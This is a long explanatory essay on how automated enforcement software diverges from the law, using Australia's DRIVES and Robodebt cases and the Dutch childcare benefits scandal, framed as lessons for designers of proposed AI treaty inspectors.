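# When software misapplies the law: automated enforcement failures and their lessons for AI treaty inspectors

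## How does a legal rule become software, and where can the two diverge?

Governments use computer programs to apply legal rules to people and companies. The programs calculate taxes and benefits, compare one agency's records with another's, issue fines and suspend licences, often without an official checking the individual file before the result goes out. The practice is old. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a French income tax system that dates from 1990 and runs on some 80,000 lines of code in an in-house language. Much of this software carries out fixed instructions that people wrote after reading a law or somebody's summary of it, and involves no artificial intelligence.

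Encoding is the translation of a legal rule into instructions that software carries out. A divergence occurs when the software's decision differs from what the law requires on the same facts. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a guide for drafters of Australian federal statutes, offers a useful standard. It says that whoever sets up an automated system should usually have to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are ones a person could validly make under the same legislation.

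Divergences between a law and its software can favour the citizen, but most of those that end in scandal do not. A false positive is a finding of violation against someone who complied. Whether that person can get the finding overturned depends on contestability, which is an affected party's ability in practice to learn the basis of a finding, challenge it and have it corrected. *Code-ifying the Law*, by Escher, Bilik and colleagues, cites flawed translations of law into code that ended children's healthcare and led to fraud charges against innocent people.

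An AI treaty inspector is a proposed AI system that would examine a party's data or facilities and report whether that party broke agreed rules. Its designers would also have to turn a negotiated text into something a machine can apply. Domestic enforcement software is a sensible place to look for mistakes they might repeat.

Some laws are much easier to encode than others. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is what lawyers call a rule, because one fact, the speed of the car, determines whether the driver complied. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and someone has to consider the rain, the traffic and the road to judge whether the driver met it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. The distinction can blur, and *Behavioral Analysis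 and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) observes that a speed limit comes to resemble a standard when judges frequently excuse violations.

### One rule, from statute to penalty

Errors in automating a plain rule are more instructive than the expected trouble with standards, and *The new machinery of government* (2021) gives a good example. It is a report to parliament by the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales. A driver there who collects too many demerit points within three years faces a licence suspension, but can opt for a twelve-month good behaviour period instead. If the driver incurs more than two further points during that period, the law requires a suspension of twice the original length and gives officials no discretion. Transport for NSW, the state's transport agency, used a system called DRIVES to automate the notices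 that start these suspensions.

The chain begins with the statute. Legislators and their drafters chose the number of points, the length of the good behaviour period and the doubling, but did not set a deadline for sending the notice. Anyone can in principle notice a mistake at this link because the text is public, though statutes are seldom laid out for easy reading. Merigoux and colleagues work through the American tax rule on selling a home, which a reader must read to the end to apply correctly. One paragraph exempts the profit, a second caps the exemption at $250,000, a third raises the cap to $500,000 for certain couples, and a fourth withdraws the exemption from a seller who already used it in the previous two years.

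The next stage is official interpretation, in which an agency's lawyers and policy officials settle what the text means, including what it implies without stating. The legislators left a gap in the rule on suspension notices, which the common law fills by requiring the agency to send the notice within a reasonable time. Someone trained in statutory interpretation would know to look for such a duty, but the NSW Ombudsman suspected that the designers of DRIVES had no such training. A court can correct an official interpretation, but only after somebody brings a case.

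Officials then turn the interpretation into a specification, which describes in writing what the software must do. It includes business rules and staff manuals, and both programmers and officials work from it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, recommends that each business rule cite the section of the Act it is based on, so that a reviewer can compare the two. In DRIVES, if a licence had 35 or more days left before it expired, the system issued the suspension notice automatically. If fewer than 35 days remained, it issued nothing until the driver applied for a new licence, when the agency would refuse the application and hand over the notice. Someone had evidently assumed that drivers would apply promptly for a new licence when the old one expired.

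It is often unclear who that someone is. The NSW Ombudsman argued that two teams given the same description of a legal function would build different systems, because the work involves many choices, some of them about public policy. One is whether to accept more false positives in order to miss fewer violators. A private vendor may make such a choice without telling the agency. Lawyers who check the business rules against the statute are best placed to notice a mistake, but the agency has to invite them. Revenue NSW sought no expert legal advice on the design of its automated system for taking unpaid fines from people's bank accounts, even after the Ombudsman told it to.

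Programmers then write the code, and they cannot leave a question open as a statute can. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) examines the European Union's rest rules for truck and bus drivers, which software enforces using data from recorders in the vehicles. The regulation defines a week as running from midnight at the start of Monday to midnight at the end of Sunday, but in places it also seems to need the ordinary sense of any 168 consecutive hours. An event that runs from 23:30 every Sunday to 00:30 on Monday is weekly in the ordinary sense but fits inside no week as the regulation defines it. A programmer has to pick one meaning, and Jespersen and colleagues conclude that programmers, not legislators, end up deciding what is legal. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (Crafa, 2022) makes the more general point that code is always more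 specific and less flexible than the provision behind it, which gives developers the power to build in their own interpretation. Other programmers can notice a slip in the code, but hardly anyone else ever sees it.

The code needs input data, in this case the driver's demerit points and licence expiry date. Data managers choose which database field will represent each term in the rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns agencies to agree early on what words such as "spouse" and "income" mean in each system they connect, since the same label can cover different facts. The person a record describes is usually the quickest to spot an error in it, if the agency shows it to them.

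DRIVES produced no suspension notice for one driver who had fewer than 35 days left on a licence. The driver had incurred the extra points and expected a six-month suspension, assumed it had started or soon would, and did not seek to renew. When the driver applied for a new licence some months later, Transport for NSW refused and only then issued the notice. Because a notice can only set a suspension to begin in the future, the penalty started at that point, and the months the driver had already spent without a licence did not count towards it.

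The driver had broken the conditions, so this was not a false positive, but the software diverged from the law on timing. The agency admitted that its code was incorrect and apologised, but it had no power to backdate the suspension and could not fix the code before the next scheduled system update.

The mistake came to light only after a complaint from the driver, who was at the end of the chain and could see the least of its earlier links. Outsiders could not easily have checked on the driver's behalf either. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from Australia's federal information regulator, examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. None had published guidelines or policies on how it used that authority, according to the trade publication IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on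 Decision Systems*.

### Five kinds of divergence

Software can measure a proxy in place of the quantity the law names. Suppose a town limits parking to two hours, but its software fines drivers according to the time between a car's entry into the district and its exit. If a driver spends forty minutes looking for a space, the software counts those minutes as parking. An agency may reasonably use a proxy to choose which files a person should open. The harm starts when the agency treats the proxy as a finding, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts from income averaged over long periods.

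Software can also remove a discretion, which is a power to decide either way after weighing the circumstances. Statutes usually mark a discretion with "may" instead of "must". For example, a housing office might be allowed to waive the late fee for a tenant in hospital, while its billing program adds the fee to every late account. How far the law forbids this is not fully settled. The NSW Ombudsman's position is that officials can never fully automate a discretionary decision, and that a human signature at the end does not help if the signatory routinely accepts the machine's output. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is more guarded, saying that the courts have not yet given definitive guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion, so agencies should get independent legal advice before automating one.

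Software can also keep applying an old version of the law. For example, if parliament raises the weight at which a van needs a permit from 3 to 3.5 tonnes, a roadside system might go on fining the owners of 3.2-tonne vans for four months. Agencies have to translate the law into software again whenever it is amended, and whenever a court reinterprets a provision whose wording stays the same. Deleting the old version can also cause problems, because an official deciding today about a payment from three years ago may need the rules from that time.

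A more awkward divergence arises when software works as officials intended, but their reading of the law is wrong or unjust. Officials might read a statute on repair grants as requiring a receipt for every item, so that the software reclaims the whole grant from a homeowner who lost the receipt for a box of screws. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities took back a family's entire allowance when the parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. It is debatable whether every such case counts as a divergence, because what the law requires is in dispute, and courts may uphold a harsh reading for years before abandoning it. The DRIVES error is a clearer example because the agency later accepted that it had missed a duty to send notices promptly.

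Finally, the software may encode the rule correctly but apply it to wrong or outdated data. If a vehicle register records a sale nine days late, for example, the former owner may receive the new owner's toll fine. Reviewing the code would not reveal the fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies that take data from third parties to consider giving people a chance to dispute its accuracy.

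### Bugs and flawed encodings

A programming bug occurs when the code departs from its specification, whereas a flawed encoding occurs when the specification itself departs from the law. If a programmer at Transport for NSW had typed 53 where the specification had 35, that would have been a bug. The decision to withhold notices in the last 35 days of a licence looks like a flawed encoding, assuming it was in the specification. Its two tidy branches suggest that somebody planned it.

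Engineers use a similar pair of terms, verification and validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* defines verification by the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation by the question "Are we building the right product?" The glossary in *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes verification as comparing a system with requirements that typically come from another document, written earlier in the project.

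That detail explains why ordinary testing finds bugs but misses flawed encodings. A tester runs the program on a sample case and compares the result with the specification. Suppose a driver has broken the good behaviour conditions with 34 days left on the licence. The specification's 35-day rule calls for no notice, and the program issues none, so the test passes. Similar tests would also pass, because the expected results contain the same error as the code. A typing error in the code, by contrast, would show up in a test of a licence with 40 days left. Validation could in theory catch the error in the specification, but Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021) note in *Validation Obligations* that developers usually leave it until the last stages of a project, so misreadings of the requirements are discovered too late.

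The obvious remedy is to take the expected answers from the law instead, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that testing start from the legislation and involve policy staff. But nobody has a ready list of correct answers, which software engineers call the oracle problem. To produce one, somebody must interpret the statute for each sample case. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that for tax returns this is slow, expensive and prone to error. Privacy law also makes it hard to collect real returns with known correct results.

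Testers may not know what a given taxpayer owes, but they can partly check a program by comparing its results for similar taxpayers. For example, a blind taxpayer should owe no more than an otherwise identical sighted one. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) shows how a badly wrong program can pass such checks. Under the American tax brackets in its example, a single person with an income of $20,000 owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the remaining $8,400, for a total of $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything would calculate $2,400, but it would still pass the test that a higher income never brings a lower tax.

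Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare how fast the tax rises at several different incomes. Below $11,600, each extra dollar should add ten cents of tax, but the faulty program adds twelve, so a comparison across the threshold can expose the error. Another approach is to use a programming language designed for legal texts, which keeps each piece of code next to the paragraph it implements. Merigoux and colleagues found an error in the official French family benefits software while testing their language. Both methods still need a person who knows what the statute requires. If a tester misreads the statute the same way the agency did, the comparison will contain the same error and the program will pass.

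## What did Robodebt calculate, and what did the law require?

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government program to recover overpaid welfare benefits between July 2015 and November 2019. It relied on income averaging, which divides earnings over a long period evenly among shorter ones and treats the result as what the person earned in each. The law set people's benefits by what they earned in each fortnight, and a yearly average is poor evidence of that. The scheme's central fault was a flawed encoding of the law rather than a bug, because the software averaged incomes as officials intended.

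### The legal test

Under section 1222A of Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a benefit payment is a debt to the Commonwealth, the national government, "if, and only if" a provision of the Act expressly makes it one. The relevant provision for Robodebt is section 1223(1), which creates a debt when someone has received a social security payment they were not entitled to. To establish a debt, an official therefore has to compare what the person received with what they were entitled to receive.

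In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment on a class action over Robodebt, Murphy (2021) explains that from July 2010 the Act's income tests applied to income calculated fortnightly. Someone with irregular hours could therefore be entitled to a different amount each fortnight. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, so that it could pay the right amount.

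Section 1067L sets out the formula for Austudy, a payment for full-time students aged 25 or older. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) explains the formula on behalf of Deanna Amato, a former student who brought the test case against the scheme. The formula subtracts an "income reduction" from the maximum payment for a fortnight. This reduction depends mainly on the person's ordinary income in that fortnight. With some exceptions, income counts in the fortnight in which the person first earns, derives or receives it.

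The Act lets officials spread some kinds of income over longer periods. Section 1073 spreads certain lump sums over 52 weeks, but it excludes income from work. Section 1073A allows averaging over up to a year for pensioners, and the memorandum accompanying the bill said it was not intended to spread casual earnings over more than a fortnight. The Austudy formula spreads leave and termination pay over the period the money relates to. Victoria Legal Aid argued that because Parliament had written these exceptions so carefully, officials could not infer a general power to average wages. That argument is hard to answer, and the Commonwealth did not rely on any of the general averaging provisions to defend the scheme.

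An official also has to decide that a debt exists. In *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan*, a 1982 case about a predecessor of section 1223, the government argued that the section was "self-operating" and that no official had made a decision that a tribunal could review. The court unanimously disagreed, holding that an official had to determine that the conditions for recovery were present before recovering money. A computer's arithmetic might support that determination, but the official still needed some reason to think that the person had been entitled to less than they were paid.

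### From tax records to a debt

The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides in Amato's case accepted, describes the calculation in detail. It covers the version of the scheme that the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, introduced in February 2017. The process went as follows.

1. The department obtained from the Australian Taxation Office the payments that employers had reported for a person in a past financial year.
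2. It picked out the employers for whom the person had worked at any time while on benefit, and added up everything they had paid the person during the year.
3. It multiplied that total by the share of the year the person had spent on benefit, so that three months on benefit meant a multiplier of 25%.
4. It compared the result with the income the person had reported to Centrelink. If the two differed, it sent a letter inviting an explanation.
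5. If the post office confirmed delivery and 28 days passed without a reply, a compliance officer took over the file. The officer used software to divide the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the recorded period of employment.
6. For each fortnight on benefit, the officer worked out what the person would have been entitled to if that even share had been the actual income, and compared this with what Centrelink had paid.
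7. If the provisional debt came to more than $50, the officer searched the person's record for an explanation, such as an earlier debt for the same job or earnings that Centrelink had already verified, and made two attempts to telephone. If nothing explained the difference, the officer treated the calculation as accurate enough to establish a debt.

The scheme scaled or averaged income at two points. The department used the scaled total only to choose whose records to examine. But when a compliance officer divided a person's earnings evenly, the department treated the result as proof of what that person had earned.

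Tax records were an imperfect source even before averaging. They showed the gross amount an employer had paid during the financial year, whereas Austudy recipients reported what they earned each fortnight. Victoria Legal Aid noted that wages for shifts in late June might appear in the following year's tax data if the employer paid them in July. The discrepancy would be small for most people, but it meant that a correct tax record might not match a correct report to Centrelink.

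### What averaging does to an uneven income

A simplified example shows how this method produces debts that nobody owes. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar above $150 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. Someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming the benefit, then has no shifts for the next 13 and receives the full $500 each fortnight. The employer keeps the person on its books all year, so the tax record shows $13,000 earned over the whole year.

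Under the law, this person owes nothing, because someone who earned nothing in a fortnight was entitled to $500 for it. The department's screening step would nevertheless count half of the $13,000, or $6,500, as apparently unreported income. Averaging then assigns $500 of earnings to every fortnight. The $350 above the free amount reduces the benefit by $175, to $325. Across 13 fortnights on benefit, this produces a false debt of $2,275.

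This result depends on the employment dates. If the employer had recorded a job that ended when the work did, the officer would have divided the $13,000 among the 13 working fortnights only, and none of it would have fallen in the period on benefit. Students and casual workers were at high risk of this error because a job can continue on paper while the hours change completely. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who reported to the later public inquiry, observed in an article for Austaxpolicy that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who works full-time until February and then goes on benefit will have both high and low earnings in one tax year.

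Averaging also gives wrong answers for people who are on benefit all year, and can make the calculated benefit too low or too high. Suppose a worker's fortnightly earnings alternate between nothing and $2,000. The correct benefit alternates between $500 and zero, an average of $250, but the benefit calculated on average earnings of $1,000 is only $75. If earnings instead alternate between nothing and $500, the correct benefit alternates between $500 and $325, an average of $412.50, but the benefit calculated on average earnings of $250 is $450.

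The direction of the error depends on two thresholds in the formula. The first $150 earned each fortnight does not reduce the benefit. A worker who occasionally earns nothing in a fortnight leaves that allowance unused, but averaging applies it to earnings from other fortnights and so overstates the benefit due. Above $1,150 the benefit is already zero, so further earnings cannot reduce it. When a worker occasionally earns more than that, averaging moves the excess into fortnights where it does reduce the benefit, and so understates the benefit due. If earnings always stay between the two thresholds, for example by alternating between $300 and $700, averaging gives the correct total.

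A debt can be wrong even when the total used to calculate it is correct. Averaging makes some fortnights look overpaid and others underpaid, so the calculated debt depends heavily on whether officials offset the apparent overpayments against the apparent underpayments. The table applies both methods to 26 fortnights in which the person reported all their income and received the correct benefit.

| Earnings in alternate fortnights | Correct average benefit | Benefit on averaged income | Result with offsetting | Result without offsetting |
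|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $2,000 | $250.00 | $75.00 | False debt of $4,550 | False debt of $5,525 |
| $300 and $700 | $325.00 | $325.00 | No debt | False debt of $1,300 |
| $0 and $500 | $412.50 | $450.00 | Apparent underpayment of $975 | False debt of $650 |

Without offsetting, the worker in the bottom row would receive a bill even though, on the averaged figures, Centrelink owed the worker money.

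It is not entirely clear which method the real system used. According to the facts agreed by the Commonwealth of Australia, officers took the difference for each fortnight and aggregated the differences, which could mean either method. Amato's file contains a more definite example. Centrelink had failed to pay her for one fortnight in which she was entitled to Austudy. Officials recognised this twice but did not deduct the missing payment from her alleged debt either time. That was a real underpayment, however, so it does not establish how the software handled a fortnight that only looked underpaid because of averaging.

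### The debt raised against Deanna Amato

Amato worked for a café company during the 2011–12 financial year and began full-time study in February 2012. She became eligible for Austudy on 21 March, but Centrelink paid her from 4 April, based on the earnings she reported for each fortnight. By the end of June she had received $2,882.20.

Almost six years later, in February 2018, a compliance officer opened her file. Amato had moved house and had not answered the department's letters or calls. The tax record showed earnings of $24,811 between 1 July 2011 and 30 June 2012. Dividing this by 366 days gave $67.79 a day, and multiplying by 14 gave $949.05 a fortnight. For every fortnight from 21 March to 26 June, the officer replaced the income Amato had reported with this figure, which produced a debt of $2,924.28. The department added a penalty of $291.10.

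The alleged debt, even without the penalty, was larger than the total Austudy Amato had received in the period, because the officer had wrongly included the fortnight from 21 March to 3 April, for which Centrelink had paid her nothing. When she telephoned in February 2019, another officer carried out what the department called a quality compliance check and removed that fortnight. The debt fell to $2,504.42, but the officer did not change the income averaging.

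Amato sued in June 2019. The following month the department used its legal power to demand information from her former employer and her bank, and both replied within two weeks. Using her actual earnings, an official found that Centrelink had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $3.81 in another. Her other payments were correct, but Centrelink had also failed to pay the $482.83 due for the fortnight from 21 March. Overall, the government had underpaid her by $485.16, but the department wrote to her that she owed $1.48 and that it would waive the debt.

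A human officer, not the computer alone, decided that Amato owed the money, a little over a day after first running the figures. The officer was following the department's Operational Blueprint, a staff manual of the kind that forms part of a system's specification. Its rules allowed officers to treat averaged tax data as suitable information about a person's earnings, but the income the person had reported at the time counted only if Centrelink had already verified it or the officer could verify it in conversation.

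The instructions required the officer to look at the screen showing Amato's recorded earnings for each fortnight and then disregard them, although they were the only figures on file for the periods that section 1067L made relevant. Adding a person to an automated process, a common safeguard, could not have worked here because the error was in the manual as well as the software. An officer who doubted the averaging would have had to depart from the instructions to apply the statute.

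### What the court orders settled

The Commonwealth never defended the calculation at a hearing. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the Commonwealth wrote to the Federal Court on 25 November 2019 conceding that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of Amato's tax refund were unlawful. Justice Davies made orders by consent two days later.

The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the court's reasoning. The officer had concluded that Amato owed a debt by assuming that she earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts. There was "no probative material" to support that assumption, and the earnings she had reported were evidence against it. The conclusion was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", which in administrative law means that it lacked a logical basis in the evidence. The court also ordered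 the government to pay Amato's legal costs and $92.06 in interest.

Consent orders in one person's case are of limited use as a statement of the law. The Federal Court's 2021 declarations went further because they covered the whole class action, though the Commonwealth had agreed to them too. Under the declarations, a decision to raise a debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the official assumed, solely from averaged tax data, that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they reported. The declarations do not apply if the official had evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight, or other evidence to support the assumption. They therefore do not forbid averaging the wages of a clerk on a fixed salary, which would be a reasonable inference.

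Some recipients had earned more than they reported, so an invalid decision does not prove that the person had received the correct benefit. In the class action, the Commonwealth argued that several of the applicants did owe money, even though officials had used an unlawful method to assert the debts. Not every Robodebt was a false positive, but averaging could not distinguish the people who owed money from those who did not.

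### How the scheme was approved

Government lawyers saw the problem before the scheme existed. The Department of Human Services set out the scheme's essential features in an internal minute in June 2014 without identifying legislation as an obstacle, according to the Law Society Journal article *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The Department of Social Services, on whose behalf Centrelink made the payments, learned of the idea in October and sought legal advice. In November, the lawyers advised that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation".

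More warnings followed in January 2015. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that Murray Kimber, a branch manager at Social Services, said the plan would need legislative change. Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager there, told Human Services by email that his department did not support the proposal because it was inaccurate and probably unlawful. He added that it ran counter to the purpose of assessing earnings by the fortnight, which was to get money to people when they most needed it. The fortnightly test was therefore a deliberate policy, not a clerical detail that a yearly figure could replace.

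The findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, give the clearest account of what happened next. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people whom Holmes referred for investigation, reproduces many of these findings, including some from an originally confidential chapter. On 12 February 2015, Human Services sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. The Royal Commission found that the minute's wording acknowledged that averaging was likely to misstate fortnightly income and would require a change in the law. Morrison authorised further work on 20 February.

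The Cabinet committee responsible for spending approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 as part of a budget measure called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments". The earlier warning was gone by then, and the document given to the committee mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. Parliament never received a bill to change the fortnightly test. The February minute had linked averaging to 866,857 planned reviews and savings of about $1 billion, which gave officials a strong incentive to keep pursuing the proposal.

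The legal question came up again in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme after public criticism. Social Services gave the Ombudsman's office the 2014 advice along with new, more favourable advice. It said the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal because Human Services had since revised its plans. The Royal Commission found this false. It also found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced the result. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislative requirements. Averaging continued for another two and a half years, until the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave contrary advice in September 2019.

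### Was averaging a long-standing practice?

One defence of the scheme is that Centrelink had always averaged incomes when people did not respond, and that Robodebt only used better technology to do it. Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had told him it was established practice to average tax data when a recipient did not reply and there was no other evidence. If that were right, ministers would have had less reason to suspect a legal problem in 2015.

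The February 2015 minute weakens the defence that averaging was an established practice. According to the Royal Commission, the minute acknowledged that using averages as the basis for determining entitlement was a change in how Centrelink assessed income and calculated debts. The Royal Commission found Morrison's evidence on this point untrue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

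In his research for the inquiry, Whiteford also found that averaging was completely inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, governments had amended the legislation more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, so it makes little sense in a system that encourages irregular work. Whiteford warned of the error in 2017, and recalled thinking at the time that officials could not possibly have done this.

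The defence would fail in law even if its history were correct. An agency does not acquire a power by using it for a long time, and a debt under section 1223 required a payment to which the person was not entitled, regardless of how Centrelink had usually measured income. Earlier averaging might help explain why some officials were slow to object, but it could not excuse those who had read the 2014 advice.

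### Who was responsible

When Murphy approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, he called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little in the material before him to prove that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He recalled the saying that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The later inquiries, which had more internal documents and far more testimony, make that explanation harder to accept. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people against whom the Royal Commission had made adverse findings, and broadly agreed with the Royal Commission about only two of them.

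| Person and position | Royal Commission's findings | Anti-corruption commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Knew of the averaging and the legal advice, and did nothing to ensure that Cabinet learned of them | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
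| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly withheld advice that averaging was unlawful in 2017, and overstated the case for its lawfulness in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee, and later acted to keep the unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
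| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Understood that the proposal used averaging and had received a warning about the law | No corrupt conduct |

Even the two agreements are not exact. The Royal Commission criticised Withnell over what Cabinet did not learn, whereas the anti-corruption commission's finding concerns his dealings with colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. The two bodies were answering different questions about the other four people. Corrupt conduct is a statutory category that covers, among other things, breaches of public trust and behaviour that could harm the honest or impartial exercise of official powers. The anti-corruption commission also follows case law that requires stronger proof for more serious allegations. It cleared the four of corruption in that sense, but did not endorse everything they did or confirm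 the Royal Commission's findings against them.

The report is unlikely to lead to any prosecution. The commission judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Withnell or Wilson had committed an offence, partly because key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

The Royal Commission's recommendations may be more useful to designers of enforcement systems than its findings about individuals. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, and that any legal advice on this accompany the proposal to Cabinet. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. These measures address the step between legal interpretation and specification, where Robodebt went wrong. The Royal Commission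 also recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An outside lawyer who saw the rule for dividing annual earnings could have compared it with section 1067L in an afternoon.

### Refunds and settlements

The Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund all repayments on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and it reduced to zero any such debts on which nothing had been paid. It had returned $707.9 million by the time the class action settled that November.

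The settlement that Murphy approved in June 2021 added $112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds already promised. This money was mainly a substitute for interest on what the government had taken. About 394,000 people were to share it, so the average payment would be below $300. Another 202,000 members of the class received nothing, because officials had calculated or recalculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar records. Murphy thought their claims would probably have failed at trial because the income figures were accurate, even if a Robodebt letter had prompted people to supply them. He let members who had objected to the settlement leave the class and keep their right to sue.

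In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026.

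## Why did Dutch parents have to repay their whole childcare allowance?

The Dutch tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid the year's childcare costs in full had no right to any allowance for that year, so a shortfall of a few hundred euros could become a debt of ten thousand. This all-or-nothing reading is the main reason families in the childcare benefits scandal owed such large sums. Robodebt's averaging contradicted the statute and the Australian government never defended it at a hearing, but the Dutch authority defended its reading in court for years and usually won. Dutch officials made matters worse by cutting off whole groups of families on suspicion and refusing affordable payment plans to people they had labelled as cheats. They also used a risk model that took nationality into account.

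### Advance payments and later settlement

The allowance began in 2005. Parents bought care from a registered childcare centre or childminder, and the state covered part of the price, paying more for those with lower incomes. According to the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020), the benefits office, a department of the tax authority, paid and recovered the money, while the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions.

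Parents estimated their childcare costs for the coming year, and the benefits office paid advances on that estimate with very little checking. Parents had to pay the rest of the bill themselves, which was called their own contribution. After the year ended, the office calculated the allowance actually due and reclaimed any excess. Parents had to be able to prove their contribution with bank statements, according to the *Opinion on the legal protection of citizens* (2021) from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

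Some repayments are unavoidable in such a system, because hours, prices and incomes change during a year. The poorest parents had the most to lose, since they received the largest allowances. The benefits office also had an inadequate computer system until 2011, and sometimes checked claims up to five years after awarding them.

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the benefits office to apply the rules mechanically and thought exceptions would interfere with that. The body that represents the courts worried that such a clause would lead to frequent appeals. Parliament eventually passed a hardship clause, but the Venice Commission notes that it covered only the effects of the assets test.

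### From a missing €300 to a debt of €10,000

In a lecture in April 2019, the jurist Michiel Scheltema gave an example with simplified figures from a real 2016 case. Childcare costs €11,300, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parent owes €1,300. The parent pays the whole allowance to the childcare centre but can account for only €1,000 of the contribution. The benefits office then demands the full €10,000 back, although the children attended and the centre received all of the state's money.

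The parent can prove payment of €11,000 out of €11,300, or about 97%. Reducing the allowance in the same proportion would bring it to about €9,735, leaving €265 to repay. The all-or-nothing reading therefore made the debt almost 38 times as large.

The statutes do not obviously lead to the larger figure. Article 1.7 of the Childcare Act made the allowance depend on the parents' ability to pay and the cost of childcare in that year, and article 1.52 required an agreement with the provider. The general act on income-dependent schemes (Awir in Dutch) obliged parents to supply information on request and allowed the benefits office to revise an advance. Under article 26 of the Awir, as worded until 2021, a parent whose advance turned out to be too high "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery".

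Article 26 required parents to repay the entire amount being recovered, which was not necessarily the entire allowance. If the office had revised the allowance in Scheltema's example from €10,000 to €9,735, the parent would have had to repay only the €265 difference. To demand the full €10,000, the office also had to assume that a parent who could not prove full payment had not received childcare on the agreed terms and was therefore entitled to nothing, an assumption found in neither act.

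The office treated paperwork errors the same way. An error on one week's timesheet or a missing signature on a contract could cost a parent the whole year's allowance. The Donner Committee, which the government appointed in 2019 to review the scandal, pointed out that the text of the law did not require a signature.

### How the highest court approved the reading

In 2009 the benefits office asked the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero for parents who had not paid their own contribution. He replied that this was "arguable", but that the office could grant a partial allowance instead and should assess each case on its merits. The office chose zero because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and then sought a court precedent to confirm its choice.

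Some parents won in the lower courts, but the office appealed to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. A different division of the Council had recommended a hardship clause. Professor S.E. Zijlstra traced for the House of Representatives how the court's case law developed. The main rulings were as follows.

| Date | Situation | What the court held |
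|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2011 | A childminding agreement lacked the hourly price, the number of hours and the duration | There was no valid agreement, so there was no right to an advance |
| 17 August 2011 | A tenant had to repay housing benefit, which the Awir also governed | The Awir gave officials no power to waive or reduce a recovery |
| 19 December 2012 | A parent had proved payment of much of the cost, but not all | The office was right to set the allowance at zero |
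| 21 August 2013 | A parent pleaded serious financial hardship | Hardship could not reduce the debt, because of article 26 |
| 8 June 2016 | A parent asked for an allowance in proportion to the costs proved | The law left no room to take partial payment into account |
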